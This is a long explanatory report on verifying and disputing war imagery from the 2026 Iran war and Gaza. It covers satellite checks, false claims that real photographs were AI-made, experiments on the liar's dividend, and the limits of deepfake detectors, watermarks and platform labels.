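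The EU had announced one such delay. In July, at US request, it ordered a 24-hour hold on Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data for a small area of the Gulf of Oman, then declared the decision void two weeks later. In the autumn, Bellingcat found that images of the Gulf of Oman were still arriving late. A one-day delay does little harm to most investigations, but an undeclared delay is more troubling because a researcher who finds no new image may wrongly conclude that no satellite passed.

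### Checking Iran's pictures of American bases

Unlike the Minab investigators, the Washington Post wanted to know what Iran had done to US bases, and most of the recent sharp pictures came from Iran. Iranian state-affiliated media had published satellite images that they claimed showed more than a hundred successful strikes. An obvious way to forge such an image would be to paint damage onto a real picture of a base.

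The reporters first identified the place each image showed. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that they geolocated 128 images. They overlaid the images on the latest sharp Planet pictures available to check whether the buildings and roads matched. This could expose an invented base, but not invented damage to a real one.

To check whether Iran had faked the damage in its images, they needed pictures taken after the strikes by someone else. They compared 109 of the images with ones from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, looking for a change at the same spot. At 10 metres per pixel, a burnt warehouse should appear as a dark patch. If Iran had edited the damage in, the Sentinel-2 image would show an unchanged roof. The comparisons suggested that the Iranian images were legitimate.

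In a separate search of older Planet images, the Post found ten damaged or destroyed structures that did not appear in Iran's pictures. In all, it counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that had been damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged.

The total is more reliable than some of the individual items in it. Nineteen of the 128 images were not checked against Sentinel-2, and a small radar dish may be too small for Sentinel-2 to show, so the evidence for such items depends more heavily on Iran. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that recent Planet images would have given the team full confidence that the pictures were real. The method also cannot measure Iran's accuracy, because Iran had no reason to publish its misses.

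### Faking the view from above

A satellite image is in some ways easier to forge than a video. It is a single still picture from one angle, forgers can start from real images of nearly every place, and few viewers know what a bombed building looks like from space. Viewers may also believe a forgery because satellite evidence from places such as El Fasher has earned trust.

The most common problem early in the Iran war was real satellite images that had been altered, rather than outright forgeries. MizarVision, a Chinese company, published a stream of images showing US military activity. Krishna Karra, who analyses satellite data for Bloomberg News, told CJR that many were American commercial pictures recoloured or enlarged with AI. The bases in them were real, but anyone who counts or identifies planes in an AI-enlarged picture is relying partly on detail the software generated.

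In July 2026, Google added image generation to Google Earth, which let users create fake satellite images in the same program that many investigators use as a reference for real ones. Google quickly reversed the change after journalists and others objected.

An unaltered image can still mislead if someone staged the scene. וולמן (2026), in *לא רק טילים ומטוסים*, describes dummy targets in the Iran war as well as AI-manipulated satellite pictures.

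Satellites follow known orbits, so investigators can usually test a suspicious satellite image in ways they can't test a phone clip. They can ask the supposed supplier whether it took a picture at that place and time, and look for another satellite's picture from the same week. Karra prefers to treat images as a long series of measurements rather than a single before-and-after pair. This also makes forgery harder, because a fake has to fit every picture before and after it.

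When companies withhold their archives, investigators have to do much of that checking with Sentinel-2 images. These would reveal that a forger had erased a whole district, but probably not that one had added a hole to a school's roof.

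## Real images from Gaza and Iran called fake

On 2 March 2026, two days after the missiles hit the Minab school, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of small graves in rows. People soon called it fake. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* noted that in the first days of the war, social media users were flagging real images as false as well as sharing false ones as real.

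### The graves at Minab

Critics made two incompatible claims about the photograph. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora said it was AI-generated, according to Alimardani and Rigot. In India, Shashank Shekhar Jha, a lawyer and supporter of the governing BJP, said it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. He was replying to a spokesperson for the opposition Congress party, so the dispute was at least partly about Indian politics. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News (2026) reported that his post had more than 600,000 views and 3,000 shares. Some chatbots also gave wrong answers about the photograph.

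Alt News traced the picture to Araghchi's post and found that Reuters had also published it on 2 March. Reuters credited it to an Iranian government media office and an Iranian news agency, so the caption adds little evidence. Alt News found much better evidence by matching a photograph of the same burial site, posted by Iran's embassy in India, to the Google Maps view of Minab's cemetery. The match rules out Indonesia and makes an invented scene very unlikely. It does not show who the graves were for, but there is independent evidence of the children's deaths.

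An AI-generated picture of the burial circulated at the same time. Full Fact found that it did not match the images released by Iranian state media, and that the earliest account known to have posted the picture called it symbolic.

In July, a Fox News interviewer asked President Trump about images from Minab of fragments that appeared to come from American Tomahawk missiles, and whether old intelligence or a mistake could have led to the strike. Trump agreed that it could, then said it was "also possible that those images that you have are AI generated", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *Trey Yingst Interviews President Trump at the White House* (2026). He gave no evidence for this. In the same interview, he said that a lot of the footage of large crowds mourning in Iran was AI-generated.

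Snopes' *Saturday Edition* had already reported that the fact-checking site found the fragment photographs authentic. A better objection would have been that the fragments' origin was unconfirmed. Calling the photographs AI also doesn't address the other evidence. The research group Forensic Architecture, for example, built a 3D model of the school from photographs and videos on the school's website, some taken only weeks before the strike. Samaneh Moafi, who helps run the group's research, described the model in Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI* (2026). The pictures of book fairs and Mother's Day ceremonies are good evidence that the building was a school, though they can't show whose missile hit it.

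### Niloofar Square and the invented heatmaps

On 1 March a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran. Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath for the Student News Network, a state-affiliated outlet, and the Guardian and the Telegraph published his pictures. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted coloured "heatmaps" of the photographs and answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that the pictures were "very likely all AI-generated images". In *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) investigated the claim.

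Forensic software can use a heatmap, which colours a picture according to a measured value, to mark areas that look altered. Nikos Sarris, a researcher at the verification group MeVer, said that these heatmaps did not identify any meaningful flaws. He added that detectors for AI-generated images usually assess the whole picture, whereas maps of suspicious patches are more typical of tools that detect older kinds of editing. İlke Demir, who runs a start-up that works on the origins of content, thought the heatmaps were themselves AI-generated. Their legend read "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense as a scale.

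Kouchari replied on Instagram with what he labelled the original and edited versions of his photographs, side by side. The people were in identical positions, but the edited versions were much more heavily processed. Such editing filters sometimes include AI tools and can confuse detectors, so a detector might have flagged the published pictures even if the scene was real. Kouchari wrote that he did not expect even the raw files to persuade his accusers. His post had 615 likes when he deleted it. anlen and Alimardani give no view count for the heatmaps, but say they spread quickly and that people cited them as proof.

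The best evidence that the image was real came from another photographer, Hamid Vakili, who had recorded the same scene seconds later from a different position and whose pictures showed other victims. This corroboration was imperfect because the same agencies, Parspix and Abaca, distributed both men's work.

There was also some reason to suspect this supply route. Abaca had also distributed SalamPix's manipulated pictures, which fooled DW's own newsroom among others, as Baig and Kietzmann (2026) acknowledged in *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*. Abaca's record was a good reason to check Kouchari's photographs, and a check would have turned up Vakili's, but that record does not support the heatmaps.

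### The Tehran crowd and error level analysis

On 9 March the New York Times published Arash Khamooshi's photograph of a huge crowd in Tehran's Enghelab Square celebrating the announcement of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader. The same day, an X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute, which describes itself as co-founded by a scientist in Australia, posted a thread calling the picture "manufactured". The thread had more than 600,000 views, and Iranians abroad shared screenshots of it on Instagram.

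The institute's main evidence was an error level analysis, a method for finding parts of a JPEG picture that were pasted in from elsewhere. JPEG compression saves space by discarding detail. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block with numbers for its coarse and fine patterns, and rounds those numbers. An analyst then saves the picture again at a known quality, subtracts the new version from the old one, and brightens the difference.

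Suppose, for simplicity, that the software rounds to the nearest 10. An earlier save has already rounded a number in the background to 40, so saving again leaves it unchanged and the difference is zero. A newly pasted patch may contain a 37, which becomes 40, a difference of 3, so the patch looks brighter than the background. Even on an original file, the result needs careful interpretation. Unedited photographs also have bright and dark regions, because sharp edges and busy textures tend to change more than smooth areas do.

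The journalist Craig Silverman found that the institute had run the analysis on a screenshot of an Instagram post, with the app's buttons and text still around the picture. Taking a screenshot ruins the method because the phone resizes the picture to fit its screen and then saves everything as a new file. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and shifts them against the 8-by-8 grid. The background's 40 might become 36 and the patch's 37 might become 38. Neither is a rounded number any more, so the difference between them that the method depends on is gone. The result mostly shows where the picture is detailed.

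TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* lists the supposed anomalies: even noise across the crowd, unusually clean values around the fountain, and flags spaced too regularly. The first two are roughly what a genuine photograph would show, because a packed crowd is detailed everywhere and water or paving is smoother. If someone had copied and pasted parts of the crowd, the institute could have circled two identical patches.

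The method is also a poor test for AI generation, because a wholly generated picture has the same compression history throughout, just like a photograph straight from a camera. The institute's other exhibit, a "normal map", can't show whether an image is authentic. Artists use normal maps in 3D graphics to simulate how light falls on a surface, and making one from a photograph only turns changes in brightness into colours. Silverman calls this kind of display "forensic cosplay".

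Several well-known accounts repeated the charge, including those of the broadcaster Mark Levin and Eyal Yakoby, who a month later posted the AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets. Some people said the photograph dated from 2020, a different accusation that is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI made it. Two days after publication, the Times replied that the image was genuine, named the photographer and explained that the analysis had used a reposted copy. This was a sound rebuttal of the analysis, but readers still had to trust the newspaper that the photograph was real, and the people sharing the thread plainly did not. The Times could have given them something to check by releasing the original file or pointing to another photographer's view of the same crowd.

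### A man in Gaza accused of not existing

In May 2025, Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old from northern Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family, posted a photograph of himself. A Bluesky account with more than 20,000 followers, under the pseudonym Rev. Howard Arson, pointed out that the blanket in the picture had the words "pealistic" and "spfcation" woven into it. AI image generators often garble lettering, and Arson took the words as a sign that Saeed was an AI creation used to collect donations. Novak (2025) looked into the case for Gizmodo in *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People*.

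The blanket was real. Saeed's mother had bought it at a market before the war. He posted more photographs and a video of it, but the accusations continued. On a video call with Novak, Saeed then walked around the room and showed the view from his window. He also supplied his Palestinian identity card. The fundraising site GoFundMe said it had verified his campaign, which a contact in France ran for him. A video call alone is weaker proof than it used to be, but a forger would have had to fake the call, the card and the arrangements for receiving the money.

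Arson took the accusation down but told Novak he was still sceptical. He also explained how he might have gone wrong, saying that people who spend their time looking at AI images come to assume that half of everything they see is synthetic.

The odds rule used earlier for clips shows how much a viewer's starting belief matters. Suppose garbled lettering is four times as likely in an AI picture as in a real photograph. Someone who starts out thinking that half of such pictures are AI-made will end up 80% sure that this one is, while someone who starts at 5% will end up at about 17%. These numbers are invented, and the factor of four is probably too high for Gaza, where misspelt English is common on cheap textiles. Arson had also been wrong about a photograph of a woman in the rubble whose sandals, also a real product, had a panda logo and the words "HAPPY LUCKY rlorE DNUI".

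Bluesky is a fairly small network, so this accusation probably reached far fewer people than the thread about the Tehran crowd. But it may have done more direct harm, because its readers included potential donors. Saeed told Novak that he had neither the following nor the credibility to compete with his accuser.

### The aid-site video from Rafah

Also in May 2025, a viral video showed Palestinians queuing and cheering at a food distribution site in Rafah, in southern Gaza. The site belonged to the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an organisation backed by the United States and Israel that operated outside the UN aid system. Social media users said the video was AI-generated. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, examined it and found no signs of AI generation, according to Alimardani and Rigot.

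They argue that the footage was real but dishonestly framed to suggest that Palestinians welcomed the foundation. Human rights organisations had described starvation as a weapon in this war and reported killings of people who came to the foundation's sites for food. Hungry people might well cheer when food arrived, whatever they thought of those handing it out, so the cheering is weak evidence of support.

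The people who called the video fake had good reasons to distrust the foundation, but they made the wrong accusation. Their mistake allowed the foundation's defenders to treat the matter as settled once an expert had found no sign of AI, although the dispute over what the scene meant had hardly begun. The critics would have done better to accept the footage as real and ask what happened before and after it, who chose the scene, and what people at the site said when the organisers weren't filming.

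### Testing whether denial works

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments on whether people gain from falsely calling evidence fake. The researchers surveyed 15,287 American adults in five studies between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about a real incident in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, said something offensive or embarrassing. In two of the studies, some participants watched a video instead. None of the politicians was still in office or running for it.

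In four of the studies, some participants then saw no response from the politician, and others saw an invented statement that called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version of the statement stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents. Participants then rated their willingness to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

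The false claims increased support for the politician when they were made against written reports. Across the four studies, the statement about uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. If support follows a bell curve, gains of this size move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 57th or 58th. In the first study, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less opposed.

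In three of the four comparisons using video, the claims produced no significant gain in support. The exception was the attack on opponents in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. That was just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. People were also more aware of deepfakes by then. In the February 2021 study, 22% of participants had never heard of them, compared with 8% in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues could not tell which, if either, explained the difference.

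The studies leave some doubt about why the claims worked. Only the last study, which used a clearer question, found that the claims reduced belief in the incident itself, from 44% of participants to about 35%. Some people may have supported a politician more for fighting back. Calling a story misinformation worked better than apologizing, but not significantly better than a plain denial. General trust in the media did not fall after a single false claim. In another experiment, the same researchers found that fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain in support.

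The video result is reassuring, but the last of these surveys took place before anyone could make a realistic clip at home in a few minutes. Viewers in 2022 had good reason to think video was hard to fake.

Newer experiments mostly ask viewers to tell real footage from AI-generated footage. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), participants did this for 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips, watched without sound. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used videos about health, the environment and entertainment, and also asked American adults how certain they were and whether they would share each clip. Such designs can measure how often people mistake real footage for AI when nobody has called it fake, but not how much an accusation changes their minds. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a survey of 1,354 people, comes closer because one group saw posts with wrong AI labels, and a wrong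 label on a real photograph is a kind of false accusation. But a label carries a platform's authority, while a stranger on X who calls an image fake has to rely on something else, such as a heatmap.

These findings don't apply directly to atrocities abroad. Schiff and colleagues were most successful at measuring support for a politician, whereas the question about Minab or Niloofar Square is whether people believe that something happened. Their participants could often recognise the person in the video and may have known how that person talks, but few viewers in London or Delhi know what Minab's cemetery looks like. The politician in the experiments was also defending himself, while most of those who called the Iranian pictures fake had no part in the strikes. Finally, the experiments tested text and video, but the three disputed images from the Iran war were still photographs, which may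 be easier to dismiss than video because they have no movement or sound for a forger to get wrong.

In the American surveys, false denials worked best against written reports. That result is probably more relevant to most killings under a shutdown than the result for video, because most of the evidence of deaths in El Fasher and Iran was testimony, lists of names and written reports. The experiments give some reason to think that video is harder to dismiss, but someone would need to repeat them with today's generators before relying on that.

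### Who gains from doubt

One view is that doubt mainly helps states, especially those that control the network. Alimardani and Rigot argue that during the Tigray war, the most effective way to cast doubt on war crimes was to make recording them dangerous or impossible, which required the powers of a government. States can also spread fakes and accuse others of fakery. ASL19's *Iran's Information War* (2026) describes one side using AI-generated pictures of huge fires on an American aircraft carrier and also dismissing authentic broadcasts as AI when they contradicted its story.

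The other view is that generative AI lets anyone with an account cast doubt on real images. The accusers in the cases above include Iranian exiles, an Indian lawyer, a little-known institute and an anonymous Bluesky user who knew that Palestinians were starving. None of them controlled a network. In the three Iranian cases, the accusers reversed the usual roles by challenging pictures that suited the Iranian government. Alimardani and Rigot conclude that accusations of fakery now have no fixed political target.

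Iran's government was also partly to blame for this disbelief, because it routinely lied and cut off other witnesses. From 28 February connectivity was about 1% of its normal level, so people in Minab had little chance of posting their own pictures, and opponents who remembered the government's denials in January distrusted whatever officials released. Similarly, during the war of June 2025, many Iranians assumed that the state was exaggerating the danger from Israeli strikes until they saw the results for themselves, a mistake that could have killed them.

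The second view is right that an X user can start a doubt by calling a photograph AI, but that user can't stop a fact-checker from finding the cemetery on a map. The first view is closer to the truth about who can make doubt last, because a government can withhold the record that would settle the matter. In the July interview, Trump suggested that the images of the fragments might be AI-generated and said of the military's unpublished inquiry, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." The exiles who dismissed the graves photograph may have wanted only to deny Iran's government a propaganda victory, but they also helped the United States, which did not have to make the accusation itself.

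### An old tactic with new material

People called pictures of atrocities fake long before AI could make them. In 2017 Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days", and Spain's foreign minister said pictures of police violence in Catalonia were fake. Schiff and colleagues modelled one of their invented statements on remarks like these. Two of the false claims about Minab did not involve AI either. One was Jha's about Indonesia. The other, which DW refuted, was that a genuine video of crowds outside the destroyed school showed the aftermath of a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan.

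Some of the distrust was justified, because earlier pictures of Iran had been doctored. In July 2008 the Los Angeles Times, the Financial Times, the Chicago Tribune and other newspapers ran a front-page Iranian picture of four missiles taking off, although only three had left the ground. KPBS (2008) reported that a blog, Little Green Footballs, had called it a "Photoshop fake" the evening before. The following year bloggers caught a doctored photograph that made a rally for President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad look bigger (iMediaEthics, *Fake Photo Makes Ahmadinejad Rally Appear Larger*). It was therefore reasonable to suspect the Tehran crowd picture in 2026, even though it was real.

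This kind of denial predates AI, and the American surveys don't clearly show that calling evidence fake works better than a plain denial. But AI has made the charge harder to answer. Fact-checkers could test Jha's claim about Indonesia, whereas someone who says "it's AI" gives no place, date or original to check. The defender has to prove that the picture is real, which may require the raw file, a second photographer or a witness it would be dangerous to identify.

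AI also makes it easier to produce something that looks like proof that a real image is fake. The accuser in the Niloofar Square case needed no forensic training to post coloured maps and chatbot answers, and few people who saw the maps could have told them from real forensic heatmaps. anlen and Alimardani think this is worse than a bare accusation because it damages trust in verification as well as in the picture. That seems right, but nobody has yet tested whether a fake heatmap persuades more people than the words "this is AI" alone.

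AI images of real events, like the fake mortuary picture from Tehran, also help people dismiss genuine pictures. In April 2024 somebody used AI to add a third leg to a picture of an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital, and people shared it as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. The investigator Tal Hagin found the original, but the altered version kept circulating. In March 2026 Agence France-Presse fact-checkers examined a sharp picture of a pilot with four fingers on each hand, apparently taken after Kuwait had mistakenly shot down three American warplanes. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Google's AI had produced the sharp version, but a blurry earlier copy appeared to be real, and a video and satellite images supported the scene. Dismissing the event because the picture was AI-generated would therefore have been a mistake.

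Something similar happened after bystanders filmed federal agents killing Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. An AI-enhanced image based on the real footage spread widely, and WITNESS says people used it to discredit the authentic videos. The original recordings remained credible because there were several and anyone could compare them.

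## Detectors, watermarks and platform labels

Someone who doubts a war photograph can upload it to an online detector and get a result within seconds. Most detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort things into groups. Developers train the program on clips labeled as real or AI-made until it gives the AI-made ones higher scores. They then choose a threshold, the score above which the program labels a clip as AI-made. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real footage.

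### What detectors learn

*Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that measure faint pixel patterns left by the generating process, and others that track how a scene changes from frame to frame. Some add a small classifier to a large image model built for other purposes. The newest use models that handle both images and language, and many of these produce a written explanation of their results.

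*Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports that in many training collections the real pictures are PNG files and the synthetic ones are JPEGs. A detector trained on them can score well just by recognising the file format.

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in Skyra, a detector that uses a language model. They tested it on 633 fakes that had each fooled five human reviewers, paired with real clips. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on fakes and on real clips, was 72 to 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers replaced the timestamps in Skyra's instructions with plain frame numbers, it fell to 54%. Most of Skyra's accuracy above chance had come from the timestamps, which have no bearing on whether the footage is real.

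Siwei Lyu, who researches deepfake detection, told CJR that even a well-trained detector goes out of date when its training data lacks new kinds of AI output. A detector can also fail on fakes it wasn't designed to detect. In 2024, the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* described how a detector built for AI-generated images rated a screenshot from a face-swapped video of Vladimir Putin as probably real.

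### What phones and reposting do to a clip

Footage from a place under shutdown often passes through several apps before an investigator sees it. Each app compresses the video again and discards fine detail, which contains many of the traces a generator leaves. Liu and colleagues compared a real frame of a launcher with an AI-made version that had faint, scattered edges across the sky and smoke. After 20 rounds of compression, those edges had vanished and the two frames had nearly identical noise.

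WaveRep, a detector that looks for such traces, scored a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real clip 93% of the time before compression. After five rounds of compression, it did so only about half the time, which is no better than chance. D3, a detector that measures change between frames, stayed at about 69% throughout. Reposting therefore hardly affects it, but it was never very accurate. Detectors of this type also have fewer frames to compare when a clip lasts only a few seconds.

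Phone cameras also cause detectors to mistake real footage for fake. The lens refocuses repeatedly, fast movement skews the picture, and low light adds grain. D3's false alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher on real clips with effects like these than on ordinary real clips. Footage of soldiers filmed at night from behind a curtain would probably have several of these effects at once.

War footage is a particular problem for detectors built on language models. One of them, Ivy-xDetector, had a detection rate for fakes showing war, crime, disasters or CCTV scenes that was only about a third of its rate for other fakes. Liu and colleagues think this is because real footage of such events is also chaotic and blurry, which makes the fakes seem plausible.

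Liang and colleagues simulated the effects of social media on clips by compressing them, halving their resolution, lowering the frame rate and adding an invented news logo. Five set-ups of language-model detectors then caught an average of 1.4% of the fakes, down from 46%. Adding the logo to clips that had only been compressed cut detection from 30% to 14%, a surprisingly large drop given that the logo changed nothing in the scene.

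The detectors also did worse when a forger started from real images. The five set-ups caught 70% of videos generated from a written description alone, 43% when the generator also received a real first frame, and 28% when it received a real last frame as well. Someone could use a leaked photograph to make a video of events that nobody filmed, in which the place and the uniforms might be genuine.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

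High scores on older benchmarks are weak evidence that a detector can catch today's fakes. Some of those benchmarks contain only face swaps, and many use clean files straight from generators that have since been replaced. Liang and colleagues tested seven conventional detectors that had scored between 68% and 99% on earlier public tests, by the same measure as WaveRep's 93%. On AI-made clips of wars, disasters and other crises, the detectors averaged between 44% and 57%, depending on the generator.

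In November 2026 Liu and colleagues published results for 18 detectors on 10,000 compressed videos. With thresholds set to flag only 1% of real videos as fake, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes. The test was harsh in that 60% of the videos had been compressed five or more times, and an investigator who reaches the first uploader may get a much better copy. But most of the detectors also tested on uncompressed clips were mediocre there too.

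Both studies mostly tested research programs, and companies may keep their commercial detectors more up to date. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested several commercial detectors on political deepfakes that had circulated in the real world. Reality Defender was right 93.5% of the time, while Hive Moderation was right 84% of the time in one part of the test and 45% in another.

*Do tools that claim to detect AI fakes work?* (Thompson, 2026) reports on more than 1,000 tests by the New York Times. The tools did better on real images than on fakes, and did well on real video, including iPhone recordings. They did much worse on real photographs edited with AI. When the Times tested an altered picture of a woman arrested in Minneapolis, which the White House had posted, most of the tools rated it as real. Henk van Ess worries about such "99 percent real" photographs. He told CJR that an investigator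 who relies only on a detector, or only on old-fashioned detective work, will probably fail.

The most relevant test of how often detectors flag authentic photographs as AI-generated is small. In spring 2026, NewsGuard ran 15 authentic photographs related to the Iran war through five detectors, and 10 of the 75 results (13%) were wrong. ScamAI produced six of those errors, and the other four tools were wrong about 7% of the time.

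People are not much better than detectors. Liu and colleagues asked 225 people, including 13 AI specialists, to judge 22 clips. The participants were right 55% of the time, no better than if they had called every clip fake, and the specialists did no better than the students who took part. In a larger study by Liang and colleagues, reviewers recognised 60% of generated clips but also mistook real clips for generated ones 23% of the time. They were right about clips from Seedance 2.0, a commercial generator, only 41% of the time.

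### What a detector's flag is worth

To judge how likely a flagged clip is to be fake, an editor needs to know both the detector's error rates and what share of incoming clips are fake. Suppose, hypothetically, that a newsroom receives 1,000 clips, 200 of them synthetic, and its detector catches 85% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real clips. The detector will flag 170 fakes and 80 real clips, so nearly a third of the 250 flagged clips will be real.

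Now suppose the clips are badly degraded, and the detector catches 65% of fakes and wrongly flags 25% of real clips. It flags 330 clips, and 200 of them are real. An editor who discarded every flagged clip would lose more real clips than fakes, and 70 fakes would still get through.

The table adds two detectors at the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured on their compressed videos.

| Detector | Fakes flagged (of 200) | Real clips flagged (of 800) | Share of flagged clips that are real |
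|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, good footage | 170 | 80 | 32% |
| Invented, degraded footage | 130 | 200 | 61% |
| D3, default threshold | 148 | 351 | 70% |
| WaveRep, threshold set for 1% false alarms | 28 | 8 | 22% |

D3's actual results are therefore worse than those of the invented "degraded" detector. A flag from WaveRep is stronger evidence that a clip is fake, but WaveRep misses 172 of the 200 fakes, so a clip it passes is almost as likely to be fake as it was before the check.

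Flags become less reliable when fakes are rarer. If only 50 of the 1,000 clips were synthetic, the better of the hypothetical detectors would flag about 43 fakes and 95 real clips. That share of fakes may be closer to what BBC Verify faced during Iran's January protests, when its main problem was old or unrelated video.

A second detector helps most if it looks for a different kind of evidence, since detectors that rely on the same traces tend to fail on the same clips. Liu and colleagues recommend combining different types of detectors for this reason. But a newsroom still should not reject footage because of a score alone, or publish the score as proof. Anyone who wants to discredit a real photograph can try several detectors and post only the result that labels it fake. This takes even less effort than inventing a heatmap, which the accuser in the Niloofar Square case apparently did.

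### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

Local journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders who cannot settle a case with public tools can ask for help from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which WITNESS launched in March 2023. Its pilot drew on about 40 experts from universities and companies, according to GIJN. The experts use their own tools and judgement, and WITNESS turns their findings, including any disagreement between tools, into an explanation that a fact-checker can use. In its *Expression of interest*, a form for people who want to join, WITNESS promises a "timely assessment".

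In 36% of the cases that WITNESS counted, some of the most advanced detection tools available could not give a reliable result, for reasons such as heavy compression or a lack of suitable training data. The Force takes on unusually hard cases, so this is not a failure rate for detection in general. It is still a reason to be wary of websites that return a confident percentage for almost any file.

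Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, describe a June 2025 clip of Israeli strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran. Someone had filmed CCTV footage as it played on a monitor, so the file's metadata and many of its finest details came from the second recording, not the first. The clip also exposed a gap in the tools, because many detectors analyse faces and footage of an explosion may not contain any.

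Human experts can sometimes correct a detector. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video as AI-manipulated. The video was evidence in a case against protesters, and experts found that the software had reacted to blurred areas and a red circle that someone had added to point out a detail. These were ordinary edits, so the flag was no reason to think the scene was invented. In another case, a human rights group sent footage so graphic that some experts chose not to watch it and relied on their tools. Several tools agreed, but experts who hadn't watched the footage couldn't have spotted a mistake like the one in Georgia.

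Proving that something is real is harder still, because a detector that finds no sign of AI may have missed it. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) describes a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana who dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. Experts concluded that the video was authentic but had trouble producing evidence that would convince others.

*TRIED* is WITNESS's proposal for judging detectors by how useful they are to the people who need them, particularly outside rich countries. Common training datasets consist largely of white faces and speech in English or Spanish. In one of the Force's cases, darker skin and heavy compression hindered analysis of a video of a Ghanaian politician. In two cases from Sudan, the tools could not process the language of one recording and had no suitable training data for the other, a suspected walkie-talkie conversation from the civil war.

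Under the proposal, developers should therefore test their tools on compressed files from messaging apps, and across languages, accents and skin tones. Another criterion is whether a fact-checker with basic skills can afford the tool, understand its result and use it without a stable connection. Developers should say what the tool can't judge, avoid labels such as "real" and "fake", and withdraw a tool they no longer update. Offline use also matters during a shutdown because an investigator who uploads sensitive footage to a company's website may not know who keeps a copy.

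anlen and Wojciak acknowledge one conflict between these aims. The more developers reveal about how a detector works, the easier it becomes to evade, so they recommend publishing what a tool is for and the broad type of data behind it, but not its detailed methods. That is reasonable, but developers could publish error rates for compressed phone video in Arabic or Persian without giving much away. *TRIED* calls itself a benchmark but is really a checklist, and a buyer would still need those figures to choose between two tools.

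### What a watermark can prove

A watermark avoids some of the guesswork because the generator puts a hidden signal in its output that software can find later. SynthID, Google's watermark for images and video, changes pixels too slightly for people to see. A matching detector checks for the resulting pattern rather than for smoke or skin that looks unnatural.

A positive result is good evidence that a file passed through a tool that adds the mark, but not that the scene is invented. A genuine photograph sharpened with Google's AI, as seems to have happened with the picture of the American pilot in Kuwait, can carry the same mark as one generated entirely by AI. Investigators should therefore look for an earlier copy of the picture before deciding that the scene is fake.

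A detector's result can also be wrong. In October, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation, which suggests that at least part of the problem was in the detector. However, the politicians' word is not proof, and someone may have edited an image before it reached them.

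A tool that identifies the generator is more useful than one that gives only a percentage, because other investigators can test that specific finding with another tool. On 17 November 2026 Lead Stories, an American fact-checking site, examined a video that supposedly showed damage to the Kerch Strait Bridge after a Ukrainian drone attack. Two tools detected AI, and one identified the software as Google AI.

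Failing to find a watermark is only weak evidence that a clip is real. Many generators don't add a mark that a given detector can read, and people can run some models on their own computers without adding any mark. Ordinary editing and reposting can also destroy marks, and people can remove them deliberately. Suppose that 60 of the 200 fakes in the newsroom example carry a readable mark and no real clip does. Finding no mark then lowers the chance that a clip is fake only from 20% to about 15%. A propagandist who plans ahead will choose a generator that leaves no mark, so watermark checks mostly identify synthetic clips made by people who were careless or never meant to deceive anyone.

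### The Haifa video and Meta's labels

Platforms could pass on what they learn from detectors and watermarks by labelling posts. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what stays on Facebook and Instagram, ruled on a case in which Meta had not done this.

On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news outlet posted a video of ruined buildings with the words "Live now" and the name of the Israeli city of Haifa. The page had 161,000 followers, and the person who posted the video was in the Philippines. The video, which had more than 700,000 views, was AI-generated. Unrealistic white birds flew through it, and several commenters said it was made with AI.

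The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* describes how each of Meta's checks failed on one post. Six users reported the post nine times, but Meta's automated systems did not send it to a human reviewer. Another system queued it for outside fact-checkers on the day it appeared, but they never reviewed it. Agence France-Presse had already debunked a nearly identical video from TikTok, but Meta did not apply that finding to this copy, perhaps because text had been added to it.

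Meta had three labels it could have used. It adds "AI Info" automatically only to still images, when it detects signals that many generators attach to their files. Video gets that label only if users disclose that they used AI. The "High Risk" and "High Risk AI" labels are for content particularly likely to mislead the public about something important, and only Meta's policy staff can apply them. The staff first looked at the Haifa video after the Board took up the case, and then decided it was too late for a label to matter.

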